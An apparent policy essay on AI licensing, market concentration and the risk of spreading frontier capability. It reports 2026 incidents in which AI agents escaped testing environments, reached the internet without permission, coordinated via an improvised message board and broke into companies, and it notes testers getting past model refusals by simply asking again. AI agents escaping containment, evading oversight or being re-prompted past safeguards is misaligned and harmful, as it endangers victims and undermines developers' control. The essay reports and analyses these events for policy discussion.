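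OpenAI had earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what that meant, and testing resumed after repairs. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data on 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the attack. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible.

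Anthropic started checking test runs two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 runs and identified all three incidents by the second day. The two victims it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, after a researcher had resigned over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta also disclosed an incident, but said it involved neither an escape from a secure test nor an advanced attack.

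Google took the longest to tell the public about its model's break-ins. It confirmed them about four months after they happened, and only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had told the affected companies but saw no need for a public announcement because the model had stopped by itself and done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. Google also said it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

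Outsiders could inspect only what the companies chose to show them. OpenAI gave the best access, inviting two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

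METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its findings. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Anthropic was discussing a review by METR at the end of July. Google did not say which model was involved.

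Public authorities were also in a weak position. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI used it only internally. In the United States, the Commerce Department announced on 5 May that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let it test new models before release. It removed the details from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

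OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. OpenAI locked away the main model involved and delayed its frontier training runs, and Antena 3 reports that it stopped development for two weeks. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training. So developers can stop quickly when they want to, without an agreement or a law. But each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long, and the public mostly had to take its word for it. (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called for the whole industry to slow down, which would raise the antitrust questions above.)

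Having few developers seems to have made good oversight possible without producing it. Anthropic found its own incidents within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, and Irregular warned the other affected developers before the end of the month. Warnings would probably have spread more slowly among fifty developers using many testing firms. But in the published accounts, a victim, a testing firm and the companies themselves discovered the incidents, and no regulator discovered any. A duty to report would have shortened Google's silence however many developers there were.

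This suggests that the number of companies is a poor measure of an inspector's workload, although there was no crowded industry to compare with. Anthropic alone had more than 140,000 test runs to review, and METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable", to read its 1,300 transcripts. If three companies used as much computing power as ten do now, inspectors would have fewer offices to visit but might have just as many runs to check.

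### Rivalry, shared errors and dependence

One objection is that two rivals can race as hard as ten. In the model, when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, two teams with an enmity of 1 run the same risk as ten teams with an enmity of 0.2. When capabilities are public and µ = 1, raising the enmity between two teams from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 42 to 67 per cent, about as much as adding three more teams. The public case is probably the most realistic, because real companies follow each other's test scores closely. A licence that only keeps newcomers out would not reduce enmity. An enforced safety standard would help more directly, because in the model a rule holding every team to full safety (s = 1) would remove the risk for any number of teams. The number of teams would then affect only how easily officials could enforce the rule.

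Having few companies can also make their mistakes more alike. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Irregular was testing models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and that its misconfigured environment let models from all four reach the internet. The Hugging Face break-in had a different cause, since OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in software on the company's own systems. In Irregular's case, the weak point was a shared tester, so ten developers that all used it could have had the same problem. The FRONTIER Act could create a similar risk by leaving the largest developers with only a few licensed assessors. Using several assessors with separate test systems would cost more, but one bad setting would be less likely to affect every developer.

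The objection I find hardest to dismiss would be about dependence.

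## The argument that spreading frontier capability is dangerous

If many more organisations had their own frontier models, a few of the people who got those models might use them to cause mass harm. But spreading the models is also the obvious remedy for dependence on two or three AI developers. When most people depend on so few, one company's fault or quarrel with a government can affect all of them at once.

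### One user in many

Suppose that each person with access to a dangerous capability has a small chance p of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. If N people have access and act independently, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table applies this formula to three invented values of p.

| Chance per user per year | 200 users | 300,000 users | 10 million users |
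|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02% | 26% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0002% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.000002% | 0.003% | 0.1% |

While N × p is far below 1, doubling the number of users roughly doubles the probability of at least one catastrophe. Once a catastrophe is nearly certain, as in the top right corner, adding users barely raises that probability. But the expected number of catastrophes, N × p, keeps growing, from ten a year with 10 million users to twenty with 20 million.

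In practice, users don't act independently. One attack might inspire others, or frighten governments into precautions that prevent the next. The value of p also varies between users, since a hospital's security team is probably safer than an anonymous stranger. The formula also assumes that nobody defends against attacks. A defence that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts would divide p by a hundred and move the risk down one row of the table.

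N is the number of users, not developers. One company that sells a dangerous capability to 100 million customers spreads it much further than fifty laboratories that keep their models to themselves. But the company can close a customer's account, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't count or recall the copies. The developer therefore can't reduce N if p turns out to be higher than expected.

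### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument for taking this risk seriously. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would eventually fail, because other physicists would make the same discovery. Governments couldn't confiscate all the glass and batteries, and some people would destroy cities out of ideology, revenge or curiosity.

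Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

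The argument, as applied to individuals, assumes that some technologies favour attack, making destruction easy and protection difficult or slow. Bostrom suggests that nuclear weapons may have no adequate defence even in the long run. But not every dangerous technology favours attack, and the case for restricting an AI capability is much weaker where defenders can respond quickly.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack whatever the punishment. This rate matches the top row of the table only if all of them would succeed, so p has to be the chance that a user both wants to cause mass harm and succeeds.

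He also estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require to devastate civilisation, and he treats each tenfold range of possible numbers as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers covers less than a third of one range, so the risk falls by about 10 per cent if the possibilities span three ranges and 5 per cent if they span six. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people with access would do little, whereas cutting it from 10 million to 200 would cover nearly five ranges. A restriction therefore has to be drastic to reduce the risk much.

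Some of Bostrom's remedies would concentrate power far more than an AI licence would. He thinks a general solution requires much stronger policing and global governance, and describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known. He also describes a different danger, in which a few powerful states have strong incentives to strike first, and limiting who has a weapon does not remove those incentives.

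His more modest proposals resemble ordinary regulation. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that individuals wouldn't need their own machines. This would limit access to one dangerous tool without restricting who may do biology.

### How far open models trail in hacking

How much a restriction on closed models achieves depends partly on how soon an equally capable open model appears. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, estimates that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

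AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems for people with some technical background to problems for experts with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

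AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it had fewer tests of this kind and a model might stall from poor planning rather than poor hacking skills. The simulated network also lacked people trying to stop the attack. But AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, but the testers just asked again. One long attempt at the network attack with DeepSeek cost only an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek made less progress.

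The gap may not stay this small. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps it measured in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart supports that caution. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, and it did not refuse to help with attacks.

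If the four-to-seven-month gap held, withholding a closed model's hacking capabilities would give defenders about that long to prepare. That is enough time to fix many known software flaws, but probably not to replace a hospital's old computers.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Bostrom's argument is most worrying in biology, where one attack could kill far more people than a computer break-in. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models already outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions and troubleshooting laboratory problems. But a model that answers biology questions well doesn't necessarily enable a beginner to do the laboratory work.

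Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

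The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is not meaningful. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In one task, growing cells without contamination, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62, and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial.

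The trial was also too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is good evidence that a mid-2025 model could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months, but poor evidence that the models gave no help.

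The trial doesn't settle how dangerous later models are. The participants used models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. A trained biologist might benefit more than a beginner, having a better idea of what to ask and being able to recognise a wrong answer.

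If the model raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.4, as estimated, that factor affects the formula's result less than the number of users, which varies by factors of thousands. But the same model could raise the chance by a much larger factor for someone who was already close to succeeding.

### The restricted releases of Mythos and Astra

Two leading companies have restricted access to their models' hacking skills, though no law required them to. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead gave the model to large technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation (which supports widely used free software) and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair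 important software first. One flaw the model found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking and fixing the flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

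OpenAI imposed a narrower restriction on GPT-6 Astra in September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk, meaning that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help at each step. OpenAI planned to offer the model widely but limit Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that this group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them.

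For other users, OpenAI relied partly on training Astra to refuse. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with an attack, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also uses software that blocks dangerous requests and monitors suspicious accounts, so the true chance should be lower. The company admitted that these precautions would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work.

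Both companies controlled who used the capability without stopping anyone else from building AI. But a private company decided whose software got the best protection first, and outsiders can't judge OpenAI's choices if they don't know whom it chose. One company's restraint also applies only to its own models.

### The case for giving defenders access

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would gain a few years at most. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience over non-proliferation. Non-proliferation means preventing a capability from spreading, while resilience means preparing society to withstand and recover from misuse, whoever has the capability. In the formula, non-proliferation reduces N and resilience reduces p. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks is about as useful as cutting the number of users a hundredfold, and it also works against models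 already downloaded.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* calls for academics, companies and non-profit groups to build and evaluate leading models, though it accepts that open-source AI has risks and needs its own guardrails.

The AI industry made a similar argument in an open letter on 24 July 2026. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the surprise release of Kimi K3 and calls Anthropic the most prominent company that didn't sign.

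*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter Microsoft published in 2026, admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and practise their responses. It adds that closed models can be stolen, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

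The point about defenders is a strong argument for wide access, but a company can give defenders access without publishing its weights. Open weights have an advantage for defenders who can't send confidential code to an outside company or can't risk suddenly losing a model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June because of a government order, but they could have kept using a downloaded copy.

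In a September 2026 interview on the All-In podcast, quoted by the conservative site Townhall, Vice President JD Vance complained that defenders weren't getting the tools they needed. He said companies wanted protection against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models, but "they're being denied access to it". He also objected to AI companies that create a danger and then ask the government to regulate it.

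Anthropic's figures partly support Vance. In June it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. On 6 October it announced a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals, which should help some of the people he had in mind.

But the same tools can be used for attacks. In the table's middle row, increasing the number of users from 200 to 300,000 raises the annual risk from 0.0002 to 0.3 per cent. The real number of users is larger than the number of organisations, because each one has many employees. Wider access might still be worthwhile if the new users repaired enough software to make attacks less likely to succeed. Companies could reduce the trade-off by offering narrower products, such as a tool that scans a customer's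 own code and suggests repairs.

Wide access probably helps defenders most in cybersecurity, because one repair can protect every computer that installs it. In biology, defence is much slower. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Amodei argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and wanted tests to settle the question. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that beginners could act so quickly with 2025 models, but vaccines would still be slow to produce.

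### Training, weights and uses

People who argue about "restricting access" often combine three policies that have very different effects on who can develop AI.

| Policy | What it limits | Main weakness | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting training | Who may build a frontier model | One licensed developer can still serve millions of users | Reduces the number of developers directly |
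| Restricting the release of weights | Who may hold and modify a copy | Published models remain available, and thieves may steal others | Excludes some open-weight developers and those who build on their models |
| Restricting particular uses | Who may use a dangerous capability, and for what | Someone must control the model or something else the attacker needs | Need not reduce the number of developers |

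The argument from numbers gives little direct support to restricting training, because having fewer developers doesn't necessarily mean having fewer users. Limiting developers helps only indirectly, for instance by leaving fewer companies that might publish a dangerous model or have one stolen. The argument better supports restricting the publication of weights, since publication can make a capability permanently available to everyone. But a ban on all open-weight models would also cover the many that add little danger.

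Restricting particular uses fits the argument best. OpenAI could limit Astra's hacking skills and still sell the model for other work, and fifty competing developers could do the same. But a developer can't enforce such limits on copies it no longer controls, so for a few capabilities, restricting use may require restricting weights as well. In biology, the controls on raw materials that Guha and colleagues suggested would work whichever model an attacker used.

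Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He opposed banning open-weight models as a category and pointed to research on training models in separate parts, which might make open models safer. His proposal would be approval regulation if models had to pass the tests to be released.

Amodei also said that the tests would have to be global to work. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which feature in the evidence on hacking, are all Chinese. A purely American restriction on weights would stop American developers from releasing comparable models, but anyone planning an attack could still download the Chinese ones.

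## Would frontier AI be concentrated without licensing?

In the United States, frontier AI became concentrated in a few companies before anyone needed a licence to build it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three companies at the frontier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and perhaps a fourth, xAI. Licensing can't have caused this concentration, but it might prolong it if newcomers would otherwise catch up. If the cost of building frontier AI would keep them out anyway, licensing would make little difference.

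### Why one developer can be cheaper than two

An industry is a natural monopoly when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. AI may be one, because training a model is expensive and copying it costs almost nothing. If training costs F and each answer costs c, one company can supply Q answers for F + cQ. Two companies supplying the same total spend 2F + cQ, because each has to train its own model.

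Goldstein and Salib, who both have ties to the non-profit Center for AI Safety, use rough figures for OpenAI: $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it, and revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. If that were the whole market, one company would spend $6 billion and two would spend $7 billion between them, about 17 per cent more. This is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, despite the title of their essay. But revenue would easily cover the cost of training a second model, which matters more for whether rivals survive.

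These figures probably make competition look easier than it is. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies were losing money, and attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth. But research is a fixed cost of staying in business for a company that has to replace its best model every few months.

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, is more systematic. It adapts general criteria for a natural monopoly to the way companies produce models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, then applies them to the market at the time. Any answer reached this way can go out of date quickly. Goldstein and Salib object that RAND's study and others like it predate DeepSeek's release of a strong model that was cheap to train.

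Vipra and Korinek changed their account of the market within about a year. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), written when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, they argued that the most capable models would have "a tendency towards natural monopoly". By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and Korinek and Vipra described the competition as fierce in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024).

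They still saw strong pressure towards concentration, because spending on computing power for frontier models had been roughly tripling every year. If sales grow more slowly than that spending, the market can support fewer and fewer companies. In the entry model described earlier, if fixed costs tripled every year while the number of customers only doubled, a market with room for nine firms would have room for three after four years. If the number of customers also tripled every year, it would still have room for nine. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

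### Chips, cloud companies and staff

A newcomer with enough money still has to find chips, a data centre with enough electricity, and people who know how to use both. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Google designs its own AI chips, which gives Nvidia some competition, but Google is also an incumbent AI developer and now has a supply of chips that newcomers don't control.

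Many laboratories depend on cloud companies that are also their investors and competitors. By late 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI, was its exclusive cloud provider, and was developing its own models. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, warns that such ties may increase concentration. It also mentions circular financing, in which, for example, a chip company invests in a laboratory that spends the money on the company's chips. In October 2024 OpenAI insisted that investors in its latest funding round, including Nvidia, agree not to back its rivals.

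Researchers like to work where the computing power is, so a newcomer often has to pay extra to hire them away from the leading companies. It may also find less free training data than those companies did. By one count in 2024, 79 per cent of US news sites were blocking the software that OpenAI uses to collect text. Developers can replace some of this text with AI-generated data, but that takes more computing power.

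Some start-ups had already given up their independence under these conditions. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competitive models was an important reason. No US developer needed a government licence at the time, so these cases are good evidence that cost alone can remove challengers.

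### User data and switching costs

On a social network, each new user makes the service more useful to everyone else. ChatGPT's users gain very little directly when a stranger joins, so Korinek and Vipra expect these network effects to be much weaker in AI. The leading company could still benefit by training its next model on its users' conversations.

Goldstein and Salib think the advantage from user data is small, because recent progress has come mainly from reinforcement learning. Developers give a model hard problems whose answers are easy to check, such as math problems, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. A newcomer can write good problems without any users. User data could become important again if models have to learn from practical work, such as guiding an electrician through real repairs over video.

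Established companies also benefit when customers find it hard to leave. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, note that a business may build its workflows, prompts and other software around one supplier's model. In their worked example, which uses invented values, easier switching reduces the chance of harm from 37 to 27 per cent, because customers who can leave have more reason to check what they are using. Easier switching could therefore help both competition and safety.

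Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells access to its AI and also competes with some of the businesses that buy it. Anthropic, for example, sells a coding tool that competes with tools built on its models. Such a company might give its rivals slower service. If this drove away rivals who paid $2 million in fees but won customers who brought in $5 million of extra profit, the company would gain $3 million without changing any prices.

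The temptation is weaker if the rivals can easily switch suppliers. Besanson counts three major suppliers to businesses in April 2026, and some companies use software that sends each request to whichever model suits it best.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview prompted Besanson to extend the analysis to a company that gives its best model only to selected partners. A theoretical analysis can't show that Anthropic had any motive besides safety, but Anthropic's partners got a tool that their competitors couldn't buy. Private safety decisions can therefore favour some firms over others even without government licensing.

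### AI that speeds up its owner's research

Korinek and Vipra describe another advantage, an "intelligence feedback loop". The laboratory with the best model can use it to develop the next one before its rivals have anything as good. They think this could let the leader pull further and further ahead until it has a monopoly.

A simple model helps show when this would happen. Suppose each laboratory's speed of progress depends only on how good its own best AI model is. A follower four months behind then goes through the same stages as the leader, at the same speeds, four months later, so the delay stays at four months however much AI speeds up research.

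But a short delay is less reassuring when progress is fast, because the same delay then means a larger gap in capability. If capability on some scale doubles every year, a four-month lead makes the leader's model 26 per cent better. If it doubles every four months, the same lead makes the model twice as good.

The delay will grow only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more chips to run its AI researchers. Followers can shorten the delay by copying the leader's methods or training on its model's answers. This gives the leader a reason to keep its best model private, which would also make it harder for outsiders to see how far ahead it is.

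### Matching the frontier or following it

The leading companies compete hard. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the world's best model within two or three years. Scores on the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used in November 2024 suggest that people would have preferred the top model's answer to the fourth-ranked model's only about 58 per cent of the time, and to the original GPT-4's about 71 per cent of the time. A year and a half of progress therefore mattered more than the choice of company, at least for the questions ordinary users asked.

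Prices have fallen too. The price of output from OpenAI's GPT-4 models dropped by 92 per cent in less than 20 months. During 2025, the price of input for OpenAI's best public model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million tokens.

Sales were much more concentrated than capability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together had 69 per cent of the generative AI market, while Google had 7 per cent. Frequent changes at the top show that the existing leaders compete with each other, but not that a newcomer could join them.

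The best example of a newcomer reaching the frontier is xAI, whose Grok-2 model ranked third within 17 months of the company's founding. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the frontier is open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". In xAI's case that was Elon Musk, who also controlled X (formerly Twitter), a large source of training data. His success is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary start-up could do the same.

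Most other newcomers trail the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. Goldstein and Salib say the gap is about six months, and AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills.

Matching a leading AI model can cost far less than developing it first. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on V3, a better model released in late 2024. Critics note that the $5 million excludes the research that made V3 possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes similar costs, and that other developers can now reuse DeepSeek's methods.

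Even so, their claim that a model "just as good" is cheap six months later seems too strong. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion model would still cost about $600 million after six months, and the cost would take nearly three years to fall to a twentieth of the original.

Followers can save much more by accepting a slightly weaker model, because performance rises slowly with computing power. This is a good way to sell cheap AI, but a developer that wants to match the leaders has to pay for the last gains in performance, which are the most expensive.

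DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi K3) and the phone manufacturer Xiaomi are strong newcomers, but none of them is on Goldstein and Salib's list of companies that have held the lead, and Kimi K3 fell well short of the American leaders in the hacking tests. Chips are more likely than money to be the main obstacle. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China, while Xiaomi is a large company and Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot. Probably very few newcomers could match the frontier soon.

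Companies that trail the leaders still matter to customers. Goldstein and Salib argue that the leaders can charge monopoly prices only for things that no open-weight model can do yet. CNAS is less certain where the market is heading, partly because nobody knows how demand will divide between open-weight and closed models.

Low prices also don't guarantee that many companies will share the frontier. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1 per cent as profit. That market would be very competitive on price, yet the four companies would control about 6 per cent of the world economy. Their argument is therefore more reassuring about prices than about control of the most capable AI.

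### Compliance costs and training costs

The cost of complying with AI laws matters mainly relative to the cost of building a model. Korinek and Vipra think the EU AI Act's requirements for documentation and risk management could particularly burden small companies, though its transparency rules might help newcomers understand established models. They don't estimate the cost of compliance. Good figures are scarce, partly because the EU, California and New York laws don't require developers to publish what they spend on it.

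The table therefore uses two invented costs. The lower one might pay for a few specialists to write reports and a safety framework. The higher one is the $20 million from the earlier example.

| Training cost | Compliance cost of $1 million | Compliance cost of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (about the reported cost of DeepSeek V3) | 20% | 400% |
| $100 million (about the cost of GPT-4) | 1% | 20% |
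| $1 billion | 0.1% | 2% |

A developer with a $5 million budget would avoid most of these duties, so the top row is less alarming than it looks. At the 2023 price of about $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, $5 million would pay for about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is half the EU's threshold for its stricter duties and a twentieth of the American threshold. The developer would still have to document the model if it offered it in the EU.

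A $20 million requirement would be a greater burden for a developer with a $100 million budget, because it would add 20% to its spending. But the disclosure duties in California and New York probably cost closer to the lower figure, and the FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties wouldn't apply to a developer of this size.

Approval regulation adds the risk that the authority will refuse a finished model. Suppose a newcomer expects to earn $1.2 billion from a model that costs $1 billion to train. After a $20 million review, it would make a profit of $180 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance of refusal, and a refused model earns nothing, the expected profit falls to $60 million. At 20 per cent, the newcomer expects to lose $60 million and has no reason to start.

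The risk of being refused can therefore matter much more than the cost of the review, especially to a newcomer with no other model to sell. Letting developers fix a rejected model and reapply would reduce that risk, as long as the second review was quick.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which minimum safety standards increase spending on safety, but strict ones reduce profits and might drive out the company that supplies the AI. The model has a single supplier and leaves out catastrophic risks. It shows how a safety rule could remove a company, but can't show how likely that is for frontier developers.

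### Which newcomers a rule would stop

A rule entrenches the leading companies only if it stops a newcomer that would otherwise have reached the frontier. If training costs $1 billion, and getting a license costs $20 million and carries no risk of refusal or delay, the rule stops only newcomers that would have expected a profit of less than $20 million without it. Few companies can spend $1 billion on training, so there may be none in this range.

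A rule that stops only companies trailing the leaders could still harm customers by removing the cheap models that hold down prices. That harm is a good reason to object to the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule determined who controls frontier AI.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so complying with them can't explain why none of the four top-ranked laboratories in November 2024 was based in the European Union. Fear of future rules may have discouraged some investors before then, although Europe also lacked the large technology companies that paid for much of the American work. Google and Anthropic released some early models later in Europe than elsewhere, which Korinek and Vipra treat as a warning about burdensome rules, but those delays didn't drive any developer out of the market.

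Better evidence would come from companies that planned a frontier training run and gave up. Researchers would need to know which companies these were, how much money and how many chips they had secured, and why they stopped. This information is hard to get because a company that never starts training has nothing to report to a regulator, and investors seldom publish the proposals they reject.

Researchers could also look for an unusual number of models just below a compute threshold. That would suggest developers were limiting their training compute to avoid the duties, especially if the cluster moved when the threshold did. But developers below the American threshold don't have to report their training compute under these laws, so researchers would often have to estimate it. They would also have to show that some of those developers would otherwise have matched the leaders.

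Of the existing rules, the US restriction on chip exports is the most likely to have kept a challenger from the frontier. DeepSeek and Moonshot have built strong models, and could plausibly have built better ones with better chips. This isn't certain, because some of what they know may come from studying the leading companies' existing models.

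## What entry rules did to competition in other industries

Neither the United States nor the European Union has licensed frontier developers, so evidence on how a licence would affect competition has to come from other industries. Economists have studied privacy law and medical products in some detail. Airlines and nuclear power are better known but harder to interpret.

### Websites and the EU's privacy law

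The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It imposes many duties on organisations that handle Europeans' personal data, with fines of up to 4 per cent of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. It isn't a licence, because nobody needs permission to start a website or an app. But a start-up has most of the same duties as Google, so the law is a good test of the argument that fixed costs favour large companies.

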